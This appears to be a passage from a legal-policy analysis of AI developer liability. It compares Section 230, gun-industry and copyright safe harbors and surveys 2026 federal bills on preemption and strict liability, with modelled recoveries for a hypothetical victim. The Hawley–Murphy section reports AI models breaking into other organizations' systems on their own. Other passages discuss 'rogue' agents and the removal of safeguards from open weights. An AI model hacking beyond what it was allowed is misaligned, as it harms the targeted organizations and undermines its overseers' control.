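Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. Earlier court decisions had made services that removed some offensive posts liable for the ones they missed, which gave them a reason to remove nothing. Congress wanted to protect services that moderated in good faith, but the main provision applies whether or not a service moderates. It forbids courts to treat a service or user as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided.

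In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Kenneth Zeran sued AOL for being slow to remove fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts, which an anonymous user had posted with Zeran's phone number. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 bars suits over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to post or withdraw something. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* describes this reading as widely adopted. According to the Daily Journal's *Major court cases over the past 30 years involving Section 230*, the *Zeran* court also held that a service keeps its immunity even after someone notifies it of a defamatory post.

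Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* points out that courts could have read the statute to allow suits against platforms that knowingly host harmful material. A duty to act on notice would have made the protection conditional, but the statute didn't mention one and the courts didn't add one.

The broad reading of Section 230 still protects companies from very serious claims. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed Facebook in a way that encouraged posts inciting violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Ninth Circuit held in April 2026 that Section 230 barred their claims. The Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* reports that one of the judges, Marsha Berzon, thought precedent had expanded the immunity too far and urged the full court to reconsider it.

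Other courts have been narrowing the protection. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted to them when she was young. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reports roughly 1,600 other pending cases. The judge rejected the companies' Section 230 argument in June and denied them a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). *Social Media Might Have To Rethink Platform Design And Features* (2026), an article by the law firm Benesch, describes similar reasoning in Massachusetts.

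In August, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that loses an early motion therefore has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and may have to go through discovery and a trial first. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that Meta can afford this but smaller services can't. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complained that courts had been weakening the law for three or four years.

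In the August ruling, the court contrasted Section 230 with an antitrust provision that expressly frees defendants from the burden of discovery and trial. A legislature that wants an AI safe harbor to spare a nonprofit releaser that burden should be equally explicit. Otherwise, even a generous "immunity" might leave A paying for years of litigation and give D access to A's files.

### The firearms act: exceptions instead of conditions

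The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 (PLCAA) is closer to D's case, because it protects manufacturers when someone else commits a crime with their product. Cities had begun suing the gun industry in the late 1990s over the costs of gun violence. Chicago alone sued 22 manufacturers, 12 stores and 4 distributors. Supporters of the act argued that a single successful suit might destroy the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Opponents replied that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry.

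Gun companies don't have to do anything to earn the protection. Instead, the act lets six kinds of suit through:

- suits against someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that the recipient would use it for a serious crime;
- suits against a seller for negligent entrustment, meaning supplying a gun to someone likely to misuse it, or for negligence based on violating a safety statute;
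- suits over harm that a company caused by knowingly violating a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns;
- suits for breach of contract or warranty;
- suits over defects in design or manufacture;
- suits by the attorney general to enforce federal gun laws.

Earlier versions of the bill also had an exception for recklessness and gross negligence, but Congress left it out of the final law. The cases partly support two opposing descriptions of the bill. Senator Larry Craig, the sponsor, insisted that it was "not a gun industry immunity bill," while Senator Dianne Feinstein said it would essentially give the industry "blanket immunity."

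| Suit | What the plaintiffs alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008) | Suppliers' distribution practices endangered the public | Barred, because the city relied on a general nuisance law |
| *Ileto v. Glock* (2009) | Similar claims under California's general tort statutes | Barred |
| *Williams v. Beemiller* (2012) | A dealer sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in one transaction, and the defendants broke record-keeping laws | Allowed |
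| *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019) | Advertising for the rifle in the Sandy Hook school shooting promoted illegal violence | Allowed; $73 million settlement in 2022 |
| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) | Gun companies aided trafficking to Mexican cartels | Barred by a unanimous Supreme Court |

The suits that got through accused companies of breaking specific laws on selling or advertising; carelessness alone wasn't enough. Even a listed exception can be narrow. NRA-ILA (2025), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, describes a Kansas case in which a man pulled the trigger without meaning to fire the gun. The defect exception doesn't apply if someone fires a gun through a deliberate act that is also a crime. Pulling the trigger was deliberate, and firing a gun on a public road was a crime even by accident, so the court held that the companies were immune. A similar clause in an AI law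 would defeat most product liability claims over misuse, because the misuse is usually a crime, as C's attack on D was.

State legislatures have since begun using the exception for violations of sales and marketing laws. A 2021 New York law forbids gun companies from knowingly or recklessly contributing to dangerous conditions through unlawful conduct, as Boies Schiller Flexner's *The Supreme Court’s Cert Denial in NSSF v. James Paves the Way* explains. A violation can support a lawsuit. A federal appeals court found the law compatible with PLCAA, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law allowing lawsuits* (2025). In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge. New York told the Court that at least nine states had passed laws to fit the exception, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law Allowing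 Suits* (2026).

The industry's trade association, NSSF (2026), argued that decisions like this nullify the federal law. Everytown Law (2026), which opposes the industry in these disputes, says PLCAA led courts to dismiss some meritorious cases but does not give absolute immunity. Each has an interest in its own reading, and courts are still deciding how far the protection extends. Bloomberg Law's *Shooting Victims Revive Deceptive Ad Claims Against Gun Makers* (2026) reported that an appeals court had revived a suit over a 2022 school shooting in Washington and vacated the ruling that PLCAA barred it. The Supreme Court's docket for *Daniel Defense, LLC, et al. v. Karen Lowy* (2026) shows that the justices were to consider the manufacturers' appeal on December 4.

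### The copyright harbor: conditions that courts enforced

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects internet companies from liability for their customers' copyright infringement, but only if they choose to meet its conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) lists the main ones. A company must adopt, and "reasonably implement," a policy of cutting off customers who infringe repeatedly. For one of the most common forms of the protection, it must also remove material when copyright owners complain about it.

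The music company BMG tested the first condition when it sued Cox, an internet provider. Cox had a written policy on repeat infringers, but its staff had routinely restored the accounts they cut off. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented the policy, so it couldn't use the safe harbor. When Sony and other music companies later sued Cox over downloads from the same period, a jury awarded them $1 billion.

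The Supreme Court threw out that verdict on March 25, 2026. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records a vote of 9 to 0. Cox still didn't qualify for the harbor, but the Court decided that Cox didn't need the harbor's protection. A company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or designed its service for it, not merely because it knew that some customers would infringe.

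Sony had argued that this would leave the harbor without any effect. The majority replied that a safe harbor is only a defense and doesn't create liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the harbor's conditions. She wrote that the majority "consigns" the harbor "to obsolescence," as quoted in Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026). In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most companies to keep following the rules anyway for added protection. It is too early to know whether they will.

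The decision concerns copyright and doesn't govern D's negligence claim. But if courts took a similar approach to negligence, A would avoid liability merely because it released a general-purpose model without encouraging attacks. It would then have no reason to meet any safe harbor's conditions.

### Why the copyright conditions held

Three laws are too few to prove a general rule, but their differences are suggestive. The DMCA required companies to take certain steps, keep taking them, and prove in court that they had. Section 230's main protection has no such requirement, so courts could only debate its scope. PLCAA protects careless and careful gun makers alike unless the victim can fit the case into an exception.

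Cox's opponents also had the money and a continuing reason to check whether it was following its policy. Music companies own thousands of songs, can afford long lawsuits, and can collect up to $150,000 for each song that someone willfully infringes, without proving what they lost. D, by contrast, has one claim and has never heard of A. An AI safe harbor may therefore need someone else to enforce its conditions, such as an attorney general who can ask a court to end a developer's protection before anyone is hurt.

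The copyright harbor also had force only while companies had something to fear outside it, which a nonprofit releaser may not have.

### When conditions are only paperwork

Because the DMCA required Cox to implement its written policy, the court in *BMG v. Cox* could examine whether it had done so. SB 3444 also required developers to follow their protocols, but it let them promise very little in those protocols. The DMCA leaves companies less freedom because it specifies what their policies must achieve.

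Supporters of safe harbors can reply that a developer should lose its protection if it qualified through false statements. That rule works fairly well for open-weight models because outsiders can repeat the published tests, but it doesn't help if the developer honestly reports a lax test.

If the rule requires D to show that A lied, D needs evidence of what A's managers knew, which is about as hard to get as evidence of recklessness. It would be better for A to lose its protection if it made any materially false statement about the type of harm D suffered. A should keep its defense if the error concerned an unrelated risk.

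### Exceptions that are too expensive to use

Some protections, such as SB 813's original defense, are lost only if the developer acted with intent. A common response is to add an exception for gross negligence, like the one Congress dropped from PLCAA. D could try to use that exception against a developer that never tested its model with the safeguards removed.

But an exception helps only those who can find a lawyer to use it. Assume again that the lawyer advances $600,000 and takes a third of any award. The lawyer breaks even when a third of the loss, multiplied by the chance of winning, equals $600,000:

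smallest loss worth suing over = $1.8 million ÷ chance of winning

At the odds assumed earlier, a claim is worth bringing only if it is for at least $4.5 million under ordinary negligence, $12 million under gross negligence, $30 million under recklessness or $180 million under intent. Larger cases usually cost more to bring, so the higher figures are probably too low. A gross negligence exception therefore preserves many large claims, but D's $10 million claim falls just below the threshold.

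A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care avoids the problem because D doesn't need an exception. Even if the presumption cut D's chance of winning to 30%, a lawyer could afford to take any case worth more than $6 million. The California Senate Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 10 to 0 after the bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a presumption. The change met the committee's objection mainly by giving developers much less protection.

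### Protection for people who did nothing to earn it

The fleet owner in the committee's example is the clearest case of unearned protection. It neither built the software nor had it certified, and it knew about the danger. Older laws also protect a wide range of parties. Section 230 covers users as well as services, and PLCAA covers distributors, dealers and importers as well as manufacturers.

The amended SB 813 protected only developers, so the pedestrian's family could have sued the fleet owner under ordinary negligence law. But the bill defined a developer as anyone who develops an AI model or application for use in California. If B built a medical application on A's certified model without altering the model, B would also be a developer. The presumption applied if either the model or the application had a certificate, so B might have claimed it based on A's certificate, even though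 nobody had checked B's application.

A legislature could close the gap by protecting only the company that obtained the certificate. But such limits help victims only if someone else is worth suing. A fleet owner usually is, but B and C are not.

### Care after the last check

The committee expected certified developers to take a "check-the-box" approach to safety, with little financial reason to look for new risks. It argued that SB 813 would in effect set a maximum for developers' duties, whereas SB 1047 would have set a minimum. The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 replied that independent experts could keep standards up to date as the technology changed. That is plausible, but a new standard affects a developer only when the developer needs a new certificate.

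The company behind a hosted model might stop fixing problems after the check. A can fix very little after releasing its weights, even under threat of a lawsuit, so protection weakens A's incentives mostly before release. Suppose the certifier requires $1 million worth of tests, and A knows of another $50,000 test that would reveal a danger the others miss. Under negligence law, A has a reason to run it. But once A has a certificate that protects it unless D proves intent, A has a reason to skip the test, because a bad result could lead to the loss of the certificate or help D prove intent.

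An expiry date on the certificate would bring the operator of a hosted model back for another check. For open weights, it would mainly restore victims' claims. If A's protection lasts three years and C attacks in the fourth, D's claim is worth $4 million again, but only if A still exists and can pay, and a startup may have closed by then. The expiry date also wouldn't lead A to run the extra $50,000 test unless A expected to still be operating when the later claims arrived.

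Legislatures can also put an expiry date on the safe harbor law. PLCAA doesn't have one. Members of every Congress since 2013 have introduced bills to repeal all or part of it, and none has passed. If the act had been due to lapse after ten years, its supporters would have had to win a new vote instead of just blocking repeal. A temporary AI law would need to specify whether models released while it was in force stay protected after it lapses, since copies will still be in use.

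### Whether the protection grows

Section 230 is the best evidence that courts can turn a short provision into very broad protection. It also shows that they can later narrow it, though slowly. *Zeran* was decades old when the Los Angeles jury reached its verdict, and many people had lost their claims in the meantime.

The firearms record is mixed. New York and other states have allowed more suits against the gun industry, but in 2024 Indiana's legislature barred cities from bringing them. An Indiana court had allowed the city of Gary's suit to proceed in 2007 despite PLCAA. NRA-ILA's *Only remaining municipal gun-industry lawsuit grinds to final defeat* (2026) reported the end of that case, more than 26 years after the city filed it.

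The copyright law's safe harbor stayed as narrow as Congress wrote it, but the Supreme Court reduced the liability outside it. For copyright owners, the effect is much the same as if the Court had widened the harbor, because companies that don't meet its conditions are now safe from most of these claims.

So far, AI bills have lost liability protections over time. California removed SB 813's presumption before enacting the bill, and SB 3444 stalled after its sponsor and OpenAI backed away from the immunity. But neither protection became law, so no court has had a chance to widen one.

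If a court did turn conditional protection into a blanket shield, altered models would be an obvious place to start. Section 230 didn't specify what happens after a service receives a complaint, and the court in *Zeran* settled the question in the industry's favor. SB 813, SB 3444 and the RISE Act all left it unclear whether a developer's protection covers harm from a version that someone else altered. A legislature can reduce this risk by answering the question in the statute, requiring the developer to prove that it met every condition, and preserving all claims that the law doesn't expressly bar.

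### When only A can pay

The table applies each reply to D's $10 million claim. It starts with a defense that covers everyone and that only intent defeats, then makes one change at a time. It assumes that D has a 40% chance of winning against B under ordinary negligence law, and that B can use whatever protection A has unless the row limits that protection to the developer. It excludes legal costs.

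| Change to the defense | D's expected recovery if only A can pay | If B can pay too |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| It protects only the developer | $0.1 million | About $4 million |
| Gross negligence also defeats it | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| It expires before the attack | $4 million | About $4 million |
| A loses it for a false statement about its tests | $4 million if the statement was false, otherwise $0.1 million | The same |
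| A presumption for the developer replaces it | $3 million to $4 million | About $4 million |

Limiting coverage to the developer best addresses the fleet example, but it doesn't help D when B is anonymous. The presumption is the only change that reliably preserves D's claim against A. When only A can pay, D loses whatever A saves on the claim. If B can pay, protecting A may only shift the cost to B.

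Protection could still leave potential victims better off as a group if its conditions prevented enough attacks. Without a safe harbor, D expects to recover $4 million of the $10 million loss from each attack and bears the other $6 million. If the developer loses the defense only when it acted with intent, D bears $9.9 million, and the conditions would have to prevent about 39% of attacks to keep total uncompensated losses from rising. The figure is about 29% with an exception for gross negligence, and about 14% with a presumption that lowers D's expected recovery to $3 million.

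These percentages depend on the assumed odds, and nobody has measured how many attacks any condition prevents. A legislature can still use them to compare proposals, since a stronger shield needs conditions that prevent more harm. With the same assumed odds of proving recklessness, SB 3444's published protocol would have had to prevent about 36% of the disasters it covered.

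## Congress: overriding state liability or expanding it

Developers have a reason to meet a safe harbor's conditions only if they could otherwise be sued, usually under state law. Congress can remove that risk through preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. If it blocks a state liability rule without replacing it with a federal one, developers are protected without having to test, publish or insure anything.

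Preemption can also be conditional. The RISE Act, for example, would override state claims only for developers that publish the required documents. But several current proposals would limit state law for all developers, regardless of how careful they are. Others would give injured people stronger claims than they have now.

### State AI laws and ordinary lawsuits

Overriding a state's AI statutes is very different from overriding its tort law. If Congress overrode only the statutes, A might no longer have to publish a safety report, but D could still sue for negligence. If Congress overrode tort claims too, D could recover nothing on its $10 million claim, even if A had run no tests.

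Small differences in a federal statute's wording can decide whether it blocks state injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices covered such suits, so a patient couldn't sue over a federally approved catheter. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on enforcing a state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not cover them, so a man could sue over the propeller that killed his wife.

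A clause that preserves tort claims helps but doesn't guarantee that they survive. The federal vehicle safety statute has such a clause, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court barred a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.

The president has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress through a December 2025 executive order that threatens to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from the Office of Senator Chris Murphy, describes a bill to repeal the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor an agency has the power to do so. Withholding money may discourage a state from passing a law,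 but it wouldn't give A a defense against D.

### The White House's one sentence on misuse

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress forbid states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Such a law could decide D's case, because C is a third party and C's attack on D was unlawful.

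The effect depends on what "penalize" means. In law, a penalty ordinarily means a fine or other punishment, so D could still recover compensation, though perhaps not punitive damages. A would argue that a $10 million judgment is a penalty, whatever the law calls it. If a court agreed, A would have a complete defense, with no conditions to meet and no exception for recklessness. Texas has a similar defense for misuse by others, but it applies only when the attorney general sues.

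Another passage of the framework helps D because it would let states keep enforcing "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, and negligence law applies to everyone. But the framework doesn't specify which passage prevails when a general law makes a developer pay for someone else's crime. Congress would need to settle this in a bill.

The framework also warns against "open-ended liability," but only in its recommendations on protecting children. It doesn't mention open models, though their developers could gain the most from its sentence on misuse.

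By autumn, administration officials were speaking more favorably about lawsuits. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

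That position is hard to combine with a broad reading of the March framework, because the existing liability law is mostly state tort law. One way to reconcile them would be to hold developers liable when an AI agent causes harm on its own, but not when a criminal directs it. Under that rule, D would lose because C directed the attack.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years. A year earlier, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader proposal, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

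This draft would still let D sue. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft preserves common-law remedies, including product liability claims, and generally applicable laws. The ban covers any "law or regulation" on model development, wording much like that of the boating statute in *Sprietsma*, so D would have a good argument for being allowed to sue even without the express exception.

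However, D might lose some useful evidence. The draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version. Illinois's law requires developers to publish redacted audit reports, but under the draft the audits would go to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and to state attorneys general who ask for them. D might have to wait for discovery to see what the auditors found.

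The audits would also be more demanding than Illinois's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. This addresses the objection that a company can write a lax framework, follow it and pass.

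The draft gives immunity only to auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a model it had audited. This might persuade more organizations to become auditors, since liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt a small one. But an IVO that depends on A's fees would have less to fear from approving a bad framework, though it could still lose its license. D could sue A for releasing a dangerous model but couldn't sue the auditor that carelessly approved A's precautions.

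### Does publishing weights count as development?

Trahan's office describes open-source developers as exempt from the draft's transparency reporting. The exemption seems to come from their size rather than the openness of their models. The reporting rules apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the summary lists no separate exception for open weights. A nonprofit below either threshold would have no reporting duties. A large company that released the weights of a frontier model would have the same duties as one that kept its model closed.

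The draft's line between development and deployment is harder to apply to open models. States could still regulate "distribution," which seems to include posting weights for download. But American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists release conditions among the state rules that the draft would override. Suppose a state required A to test its model with the safeguards removed before publishing it. The state would call this a distribution rule, but A would call it a development rule because the testing would come before release.

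B's role is also uncertain. American Action Forum notes that models keep changing after deployment through fine-tuning. If removing the safeguards counts as developing a model, a state law aimed specifically at such changes might be invalid for three years. D's negligence claims against A and B wouldn't depend on whether B's change counts as development.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups within days, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

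### Trahan's CLAIM Act

In October, Trahan released a second draft, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue. The two drafts are compatible, because Congress could set one national rule for how companies build models and still make them pay more often when the models hurt someone.

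Under this strict liability, careful testing would help A only by reducing the number of injuries it had to pay for. If the draft covered D's claim and raised the chance of winning from 40% to 60%, as assumed earlier for strict liability, D's expected recovery would rise to $6 million. More people could also find a lawyer, because the smallest claim worth bringing would fall from $4.5 million to $3 million, assuming the same $600,000 in costs and one-third fee as before.

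The draft might not cover D, because it is mainly a response to AI agents that cause harm on their own. It is also unclear from press coverage how the draft treats open weights. If "developer" means only whoever trained the original model, A would be liable for harm caused by B's changes. If it includes anyone who alters a model, D could also sue B, though that would not be useful while B is anonymous.

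An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, settling a question that courts have left open (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). It is clearer about alterations than the later bill. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary indicates that a business using a system could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

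### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make AI companies liable for hacking by their agents. AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own.

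Accounts of the bill's standard differ. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes liability for developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. D's assumed chance of winning is 6% if the bill requires recklessness and 40% if carelessness is enough. Even the recklessness version wouldn't make D worse off, as long as the bill left state negligence claims in place.

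A careful developer would have a good defense under either standard, because it could show that its precautions were reasonable. For open weights, a rule about a model's skills is better than one about its refusals, because someone with the weights can easily remove refusals but can't easily add skills the model never learned. Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's hacking score only slightly, so a court would have to decide how large a reduction is reasonable.

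The bill would also apply criminal penalties for hacking to AI companies, or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. C fits the description of such a user well. The penalties might deter some attackers, but they wouldn't compensate D if C had no money.

### A model bill with an open-weight clause

The Future of Life Institute's model bill is the only one of these proposals known to have a rule specifically for published weights. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

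D's loss is far below that figure, but the bill adds up harm over any 12-month period. If C and others used B's version to cause $10 million in property damage at each of 100 companies in one year, the total would reach $1 billion, and A could be strictly liable to all 100. Adding up the harm partly avoids the problem that separate smaller losses may never count as a catastrophe.

For five years after release, a developer that publishes weights would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any altered version. It is easy to foresee that someone will remove the safeguards, so the original developer would probably be liable for harm caused by a version without them. Testing wouldn't be a defense. The rule is still somewhat milder than the one for closed models, whose developers would be liable for all the catastrophic harm those models cause, with no five-year limit.

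Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. If an attack happened just before the five years ended, they could still sue about 11 years after release, or later if they didn't discover the injury immediately. An insurer would therefore have to keep money available for much longer than five years.

The bill exempts businesses that deploy or distribute models, along with infrastructure providers, universities and end users. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier companies use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. That is a good reason to protect a hospital that buys a closed system, but a weaker reason to protect a large company that downloads open weights and removes the safeguards. If that company counted as a deployer, victims could sue it only under existing law, which the bill preserves.

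Supporters also argue that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. This is only partly true of open-weight models, because D's expert can test the weights directly. In a summary of a companion bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that frontier developers have exclusive control over safety mechanisms. Developers of open-weight models have that control only until release.

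### The Senate's duty of care

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have discussed a duty of care for developers of the most advanced AI models. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that these developers would have to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Neither report describes a right for victims to sue, so the duty might not help people who are injured.

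The government might also gain the power to block an unsafe model's release, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. American Action Forum recounts that earlier in 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two closed models, and the company suspended access for everyone. For open weights, such an order would have to come before publication.

The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with biological weapons. The senators would need to specify whether "laws" includes tort claims. Even if the word didn't cover them, a developer might use *Geier* to argue that a jury can't find a release negligent after federal experts reviewed the model and chose not to block it. The argument would be weak if the government had simply not acted, but stronger if it had formally approved the release. A clause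 preserving negligence claims after federal review would make the result much more predictable.

Another draft, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, combines a duty of care with limits on state AI law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would still let states give people greater protection than it does.

### China and compensation

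Supporters of preemption argue that differing state rules slow American companies down. Representative Erin Houchin, who backs the Great American AI Act, warned that regulation could leave the country "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). At Hawley's hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst also stressed competition with China.

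The argument that Congress should override state liability law because state rules differ is stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A company that hosts its model can refuse customers in a state whose law it dislikes, but a developer that releases its weights can't control where copies go. This supports a national standard for releasing weights, but not necessarily one that eliminates liability, since a uniform negligence rule would solve the same problem.

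Competition with Chinese open models is a better argument against strict liability, which would burden only developers that American courts can reach. If an American nonprofit stopped publishing, C could download a Chinese model instead, and D would have nobody to collect from. Preemption would relieve American developers of this burden, but it wouldn't make either country's models safer or compensate D.

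Supporters of liability reply that someone has to bear the loss. Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, noting that parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that liability gives companies a financial reason to look for risks before release. The legal scholar Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that the common law can adapt to AI, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

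### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The recovery figures use the odds assumed earlier.

| Proposal | Would reasonable care protect A? | Treatment of open weights | D's expected recovery from A | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Yes, but A might not need it | Not mentioned | $4 million, or nothing if "penalize" includes damages | Recommendations to Congress |
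| Great American AI Act | Yes, under ordinary negligence law | No separate exemption; size limits spare small developers | $4 million | Discussion draft |
| CLAIM Act | No | Unclear | About $6 million if it covers C's attack | Draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Yes | Unclear | At least $4 million if state claims survive | Not enacted |
| Future of Life Institute bill | No, for catastrophes | Strict liability for foreseeable harm for five years | $4 million, or about $6 million if total losses reach the threshold | Model text for legislators |
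| Senate duty of care | Yes | Unclear | $4 million if state claims survive | Under negotiation; no agreed bill |

The Senate talks had stalled by late September, when Cruz said a committee could take up a bill only after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Reports conflict on whether the Hawley–Murphy bill has been introduced. On October 1, Roll Call described it as still to come, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it.

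Like the RISE Act, any of these bills that hasn't passed by January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the next Congress to be more willing to regulate but notes that President Trump could veto a strict bill. A Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating preemption at a December 2 event covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
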